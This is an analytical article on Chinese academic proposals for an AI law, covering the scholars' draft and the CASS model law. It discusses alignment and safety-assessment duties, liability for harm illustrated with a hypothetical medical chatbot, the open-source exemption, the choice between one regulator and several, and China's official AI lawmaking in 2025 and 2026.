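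Article 77 requires developers of general-purpose AI, whether or not their models are critical, to ensure safety through "value alignment" (training a system to act in line with human values) and other technical means. They must also make the system more transparent, assess its safety regularly and report the results to the authorities.

The Chinese term for general-purpose AI can also mean "artificial general intelligence", which usually suggests a machine with human-like abilities. The translator of CSET's version prefers the wider meaning, because Article 94 requires only "broad cognitive capabilities" that are useful in several fields. An ordinary chatbot that translates letters, writes code and explains tax forms probably qualifies. Its developer would then have to report safety assessments that Article 42 lets other companies keep internal, even if the developer is small and its model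 has few users. Article 77 does not specify how much alignment is enough. No existing method can guarantee that a model always behaves well, so a duty to "ensure" safety through alignment only makes sense as a duty to make a serious effort.

### Who pays for harm?

Under Article 85, a provider of non-critical AI must pay for harm if it failed in its duties under the draft. For critical AI, the draft presumes that the provider was at fault unless the provider proves otherwise. This presumption applies to providers, although Wang and colleagues describe it as applying to developers.

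Zheng Zhifeng, one of the drafters, later argued for a stricter rule than the draft's, which denies victims compensation if the provider shows that it took every reasonable precaution. His article *人工智能应用责任的主体识别与归责设计* (2024), on liability for AI applications, proposed that those responsible for high-risk AI should be liable even without fault. He would presume fault for limited-risk AI and require proof of fault only for the lowest-risk AI. He argued mainly that this would compensate victims more fully and share the technology's risks more fairly.

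Other articles also make users liable for harm that is their own fault. A person injured by a defective AI product can claim compensation from its producer or seller. In serious cases, they can also seek punitive damages from anyone who knew of a significant safety risk and did nothing.

Article 87 deals with users who harm others through an AI service. Suppose a shop uses an image generator to make advertisements with an actor's face. The actor can notify the provider, giving initial evidence and proof of identity. The provider must promptly forward the notice to the shop and take measures such as blocking the prompts or closing the account. If the provider delays, it shares liability for the additional harm. If it already knew or should have known about the advertisements and did nothing, it is jointly liable with the shop, so the actor can claim the full amount from either.

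For foundation models, Article 90 places liability mainly on whoever builds on the model or uses the result. The model's provider is jointly liable only if it knew or should have known of the illegal use and failed to act. This exposes companies that build on someone else's model. Cheng had complained in the roundtable that lawmakers tend to put liability on service providers, who have little technical control, and a small firm that rents access to a model has less control than most.

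### A medical chatbot, built on two kinds of model

Suppose a start-up sells a medical chatbot built on a closed model that runs on its developer's servers. A patient on blood thinners asks the chatbot for a safe painkiller. It recommends ibuprofen, and the patient is hospitalized with internal bleeding.

The start-up is the chatbot's provider, so the patient would normally sue it first. Advice about medicines can affect a person's life, so the chatbot may well be critical AI. If it is, the start-up must prove that it was not at fault, perhaps with records of its tests for common drug interactions. Otherwise, the patient must show that the start-up neglected a duty, for instance by skipping the risk assessment or operating without the licence required for medical services, which is difficult when the evidence is in the start-up's files. The draft leaves unclear which rule applies if the chatbot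 meets the definition of critical AI but officials have not yet designated it.

The patient has a weaker claim against the model company. A wrong answer about ibuprofen does not prove that the company knew of any illegal activity. If it knew that the start-up was giving medical advice without a licence and kept supplying the model, the patient could claim the full amount from it under Article 90. Otherwise the start-up pays, and can recover money from the model company only if their contract allows it. Article 90 requires such a contract, but the larger company will usually write it.

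Oddly, the draft may expose a foundation model's provider to more liability when its customer has behaved well. Article 90 applies only when someone has used the model in breach of the law. If the start-up did nothing wrong and the error came from the model, the patient might rely on Article 85 instead. A large foundation model can itself be critical AI, so its provider might then have to prove that it was not at fault.

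If the start-up had instead downloaded a free open-source model and run it on its own servers, its liability to the patient would hardly change, because the law would still cover its paid chatbot. But Article 90 exempts providers of open-source models even if they knew about illegal use. The patient could therefore claim only from the start-up or its insurer, and might recover little if the start-up were insolvent and uninsured. The exemption has some logic, because a firm that holds a copy of the model can test and retrain it far more freely than one that rents access. However, few start-ups have the staff to find every dangerous answer in a large model that someone else trained.

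### Free open-source models outside the law

Article 95 goes much further than the liability exemption, because it excludes "free and open-source AI" from the whole law, with no exception for critical AI. A company could train a model above every threshold that officials set under Article 50, release it free under an open licence, and have no duty under this law to assess, register or align it. The EU Act's open-source exception is narrower. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on the Act's research exemptions, it does not cover high-risk systems or general-purpose models with systemic risk.

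In the roundtable, Han Xuzhi justified the exclusion by saying that providers of open models can hardly control what others do with them, and that extra duties would damage an open-source community that the AI industry needs. He distinguished exempt research from development by its purpose, so work comes under the law once it is meant to supply a product to others. He excluded military AI because armed forces cannot report to civilian regulators, and household use because the law should focus on relationships where one side has far more digital power.

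Han's first reason is sound once a model has been released. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied, whereas the provider of a closed model can switch it off in an emergency. But this makes checks before release more important for open models. A developer can test whether its model gives instructions for a cyberattack without controlling later users, yet Article 95 removes the duty to do even this testing. The exemption also conflicts with his argument in the same essay that Chinese law should control the whole chain from source to end user.

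The economic reason is strong for volunteers and small laboratories. It is weaker for a large company that can afford to test its model and gives it away to win customers for its other services. The State also encourages such companies, and *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) traces official support for open source to the 14th Five-Year Plan. A duty to test the largest models would therefore be unlikely to stop companies from giving them away.

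The exclusion matters more as open models improve. The strongest now come close to the best closed models. *Open-Source AI* (2025), a Chinese research report, already described the most advanced open models as rapidly catching up. It also noted sharp disagreement over what "open-source AI" means, and the draft does not define the term. Many open models are "open-weight", meaning that anyone can download the trained model, though not always the data and code behind it. If open-weight models count as open-source, Article 95 would exclude some of the most capable AI in China.

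If a company also sells access to its open model, the law would still cover the paid service, and the company would have to assess the model before offering that service. But it could release the free version first, and other people would already have copies by the time it did the assessment.

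## How does it differ from the CASS draft, and what has happened since?

One month after the scholars' draft came out, a rival group led by Zhou Hui of CASS's law institute released CASS model law 2.0. The group launched it on 16 April 2024 at a conference that CASS hosted with the Internet Society of China and several universities, according to Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024). MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) reported that the drafters came from 20 academies and universities and one company, and included government advisers on AI legislation. Even so, the text has no more official standing than the scholars' draft.

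Both drafts put a chapter on promoting AI ahead of the duties on companies. They differ mainly over which officials should step in and when.

### The negative list

CASS model law 2.0 sorts AI activities with a negative list, and Zhou explained in the 2024 roundtable how it would work. A company needs a licence before developing or offering AI on the list. A company that offers AI outside the list needs no licence and has to file only once it has a certain number of users. If it only does research and development on such AI, it does not have to file.

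Zhou's main reason was predictability. He argued that AI changes quickly, and that grading it by risk under unclear standards would disrupt companies' plans and raise their compliance costs. With a list, a company can check before spending any money whether it needs permission. Under the scholars' draft, it may not learn that its product is critical AI until the authorities notify it after launch.

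This advantage depends on how precisely officials write the list. A company could easily tell whether its product fell under "chatbots with more than 50 million users", but would struggle to tell with an entry like "AI that may disturb public order". Under version 1.0, a national authority would write the list and update it periodically, considering AI's importance to the economy and society and the harm it could do to national security, the public interest and people's rights. Article 61 of the scholars' draft has officials grade AI by almost the same factors. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, the organisation that led the translation of version 1.0, wrote in DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023) that the balance between innovation and safety would depend on exactly what the list included.

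The filing duty became much lighter between the two versions. In DigiChina's translation, Version 1.0 required filing for every product and service outside the list, regardless of how many people used it.

| Matter | Scholars' draft | CASS model law 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers extra duties | Officials designate a product as critical AI | The activity is on the negative list |
| Licence or filing | Critical AI registers after designation; licences only where other laws require them | Licence before a listed activity; filing for other providers with many users |
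| Who regulates | Existing departments under a coordinating mechanism | One national AI authority |
| Open source | Free and open-source AI is outside the law | Free and open-source providers can get reduced liability |
| Training data | Copyright exception without payment | Fair use, statutory licences and lighter personal-information duties |
| Special AI zones | None, but supervised pilots for companies | Cities with more power over AI governance |

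### One regulator or several

Zhou wanted a single national authority so that companies would not face duplicate supervision. He called this "nine dragons controlling the water", a Chinese expression for too many bodies in charge of one thing. Under version 2.0, the authority would write the rules and guidelines, organise standards, monitoring and audits, and set up a committee of ethics experts. Version 1.0 had called the authority the National AI Office.

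The scholars' draft keeps existing departments in charge of regulating AI. In CSET's translation, Article 59 makes each State Council department responsible for AI in its own field and extends the system down to county governments. Under Article 60, each department writes detailed rules for its industry, organises risk assessments, investigates violations and handles complaints. Article 58 adds a national coordinating mechanism to guide strategy and draw up common standards on matters such as ethics reviews, data labelling and the security of critical AI. The article does not expressly let the mechanism decide which department handles a disputed case.

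Keeping the departments makes sense for a surgical robot, because health officials already know how hospitals work. That approach is harder to apply to a chatbot that people use for medical questions, stock tips and homework. Cheng Ying raised this problem in the roundtable, citing a British government paper which argued that general-purpose models do not fit within any single regulator's remit. She also said Chinese companies had found that safety evaluations of large models partly overlapped with ethics reviews. She asked for a single, clear assessment system and wanted the law to leave room for reforming the coordinating bodies later.

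Cheng and Zhou therefore largely agreed on the problem. Zhou's solution is simpler for companies, but a new authority would need staff with expertise in many industries and would have to take powers from ministries that already use them, so the scholars' draft would probably be easier to pass.

### A new chatbot under both drafts

Suppose a company trains a large closed model and uses it for a chatbot that gains 100 million users in a year.

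Under the scholars' draft, the company assesses the risks and then launches the chatbot. As a developer of general-purpose AI, it also reports regular safety assessments. As the chatbot grows, officials may designate it as critical AI, which brings registration and the heavier duties. The draft names no lead department, so the company may have to deal with the health, financial and education authorities as well as the internet regulator.

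Under CASS model law 2.0, the company needs a licence before it develops the model if the negative list covers models of this kind. Version 1.0 shows what the licensing procedure could involve. The applicant had to be a legal entity established in China, with a Chinese citizen in charge, and needed specialist staff, an ethics review system and emergency plans. The authority had ten working days for a first check and 45 days for its decision, which it could extend by ten days, so a complete application could take about ten weeks.

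A delay of ten weeks is tolerable for a model that takes many months to build. Version 1.0's rule on changes could be a greater burden, because a company had to apply again whenever technical improvements or new uses changed the risks. A chatbot company that releases a better model every two months might be applying almost continuously.

If the chatbot is not on the list, the company can launch it without a licence and file when the chatbot reaches the user threshold. This is close to the scholars' draft and possibly lighter, since having many users only requires the company to file, whereas under the scholars' draft it can help make the underlying model critical AI, with all the extra duties.

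The main safety advantage of a licence is that officials could refuse permission for a dangerous model before anyone builds it, whereas designation comes too late for that. But officials would have to judge the model from plans, and even developers often do not know what a model can do until they have trained it.

### Open source, training data and special zones

The scholars' draft excludes free and open-source AI from the law. Under Zhou's narrower proposal, people who offer free and open-source AI could have their liability reduced or waived on certain conditions. He also wanted special compliance guidelines for open source, and he wanted the government to buy open-source products that meet national standards. He mentioned no exemption from licensing, so a company would presumably need a licence to release a listed model even if it gave the model away. Version 2.0 gives officials much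 more control over powerful open models than the scholars' draft does.

On training data, however, version 2.0 is in one respect more generous to developers than the scholars' draft, which is known for promoting AI. Zhou wanted to reduce developers' duties to protect personal information while they build foundation models, which the scholars' draft does not do. On copyright, he proposed both fair use and statutory licences. A statutory licence lets a developer use a work without asking the owner but normally requires payment, so it could give writers and publishers some income, whereas Article 24 of the scholars' draft gives them none.

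Zhou's special AI zones would give certain cities more freedom to govern AI within the national legal system. A city could, for example, try a faster approval process for all AI companies in its area. The supervised pilots in the scholars' draft, by contrast, offer relief only to companies that enter them.

### Is the CASS text more cautious?

Wang and colleagues contrast the CASS model law's "centralized, precautionary framework" with the scholars' draft's "flexible, tiered system". "Centralized" is fair, since the CASS model law provides for a single national authority. "Precautionary" fits its treatment of activities on the negative list, but not of the many others that could start without a licence.

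The other half of the contrast is weaker, because Version 2.0 is also tiered. An activity under it may need a licence, a filing or neither. The scholars' draft is flexible mainly for officials, which gives companies less of the predictability that Zhou wanted for them. Version 2.0's negative list never required pre-approval for all AI technologies, although Wang and colleagues write that the scholars' draft allows development "instead of requiring" it.

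The two drafts have similar aims. Zheng Zhifeng noted in the roundtable that both build their promotion chapters around algorithms, computing power and data. Wang and colleagues describe a turn towards innovation in version 2.0, including tax benefits for companies that invest in AI safety. The emphasis differs somewhat, as version 1.0 opened with regulating AI and safeguarding sovereignty, development and security, while the scholars' draft opens with innovation. The drafts differ more in method, and those differences matter most for companies whose models are open-source or would be on the list.

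Wang and four colleagues are all listed as creators of Zhou, Cao and colleagues' *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* (2025), so they are not outside observers of the CASS project. This links them to version 3.0 but not to version 2.0, which their paper compares with the scholars' draft. Their comparison shows no obvious bias towards the CASS text, since they praise the scholars' draft as a shift away from rigid regulation.

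Version 3.0, dated 28 June 2025, keeps the negative list but moves closer to the scholars' draft by adding a "safe harbour" that limits liability for generative AI and clauses on the rights of end users. The scholars' draft already had a safe harbour and a chapter on users' rights. These similarities do not prove that one group copied the other, because safe harbours and user rights were already common in internet and data law. Version 3.0 also adds protection for whistleblowers and more help for small firms.

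### Official lawmaking in 2025 and 2026

The State Council's plans for 2023 and 2024 listed an AI law, but its 2025 plan did not. *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025) reports that the 2025 plan called instead for legislative work on the "healthy development" of AI, and that many observers took this as a pause in pursuing a unified law.

Wang and colleagues found that the phrase was already in the Standing Committee's plan for 2024, when the State Council still named the law. The change in 2025 therefore did not show that the government had given up, but it left open whether the result would be one law, several laws or amendments to existing ones.

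Meanwhile, China continued to issue narrower rules. The internet regulator consulted on labels for AI-generated content in September 2024, and the final rules took effect on 1 September 2025. They require visible and hidden labels, much like Article 48 of the scholars' draft. But China's rules on deep synthesis had already required labels before the draft existed, so the similarity is weak evidence that the draft influenced the new rules.

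An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes its new AI provisions as covering ethics standards, risk monitoring and safety assessments. The AI clause mostly commits the State to supporting research and strengthening oversight, and it does far less than either academic draft would. In April 2026, the internet regulator and four other agencies issued measures on AI companions and similar services that simulate a human relationship. A University of Cologne blog calls them the world's first national rules of their kind and notes that they treat emotional dependence as a risk in its own right.

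The idea of a general law returned on 11 May 2026, when the State Council and the Standing Committee both published their plans for the year. Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议* (2026), an interview with two legal scholars, quotes both plans. The State Council wanted to speed up "comprehensive legislation" on AI's healthy development, as well as laws on data, computing power, algorithms, property rights, security and important uses of AI. Since its plan lists these laws separately, "comprehensive legislation" probably means a general law. The Standing Committee was less definite. It asked the bodies concerned to research and draft promptly, and said deliberation would depend on circumstances.

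The list of data, computing power and algorithms resembles the promotion chapters of both academic drafts, but Chinese policy commonly treats these as the basic elements of AI. The history of the Personal Information Protection Law is another reason for caution about influence. Wang and colleagues use that law as an example of how experts shape Chinese legislation. But according to DigiChina, a government office asked a team from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences to work on personal information protection, and the team produced an early draft in 2005. The effort then stalled for years, and little of that draft is visible in the law that took effect in 2021.

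### Separate laws first, or a general law now?

Zhi Zhenfeng, one of the two scholars Legal Daily interviewed, thinks China should continue with separate laws and adopt a unified one when conditions are right. He works at the same law institute as Zhou Hui, so the academy does not have a single position.

Zhi argued that short, quick rules had already dealt with concrete problems such as the misuse of facial recognition. He also argued that AI varies so much between industries that separate laws can be more precise, while a general law that tries to cover everything may end up as empty principles. Court cases and local experiments would then supply experience for a national law, which he would delay until lawmakers understood how AI develops, how industries use it and how the existing rules work.

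The development of rules for self-driving cars supports his case. Wang and colleagues trace these rules from Beijing's local road tests in 2017 to national testing rules in 2018, a Shenzhen ordinance in 2022 and a national pilot for highly automated cars in 2023. Each step drew on experience with real vehicles. But they found that local laws on AI in general mostly repeat existing provisions and promote local industry, so those laws provide much less to learn from.

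Courts can also sometimes resolve AI disputes without a new law. Phoebe Zhang (2026) reported in *Surge in AI-related court cases* that a Hangzhou company told a worker AI could replace him, then fired him when he refused a demotion and a pay cut. The court ruled for the worker under existing labour law, because replacing him to save money was not a "material change in objective circumstances". Article 37 of the scholars' draft might not have helped him, since it restricts dismissals decided solely by AI, not dismissals made to replace workers with AI. Still, experts told Zhang that the lack of a unified framework was making the growing number of AI cases harder to handle.

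Zhi's conditions have no clear end point, which weakens his argument. AI will keep changing, so lawmakers can always say that they do not yet understand it well enough. His priorities for the next three to five years also include much of what a general law would contain. He wants clear rules on training data, a division of responsibility between developers, providers and users, and a higher legal rank for algorithm filing and safety assessments.

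Dai Xin of Peking University, the other scholar in the interview, emphasized an overall framework more. He wanted legislation to identify the values that everyone in the industry must consider, and to specify who decides which questions and by what procedure. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) merges the two men's answers into one English text, which hides this difference.

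Several of the seven drafters had already proposed a middle course between passing a detailed code and waiting a long time to legislate. In the roundtable, Zheng argued that an AI law should leave gaps where people do not yet agree, for example on property rights in data, and let later laws fill them. Zhang Linghan's 2024 article on "general provisions" took the same approach. In 2026 she described China's approach as rapid and targeted, which fits Zhi's account of what has happened so far, but in doing so she did not withdraw her earlier argument for a general law.

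### The Zhejiang draft

In October 2026, four law and legislation institutes, most of them part of Zhejiang University, published another academic draft, the "Zhejiang University version 1.0". In *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉*, a report for the business news outlet Caixin, Yi and Shan (2026) describe some of the questions the draft is meant to answer. These include whether a company may train a model on an illustrator's work without permission, how far a provider is responsible when a language model gives a wrong answer, and how someone whose face appears in a deepfake video can collect evidence and enforce their rights.

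Scholars told Caixin that the new draft protects users through specific rules and addresses companies' complaints about repeated compliance work, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small firms. Cheng and Zhou had raised much the same complaints in 2024, so two and a half years of narrow rules had apparently not resolved them.
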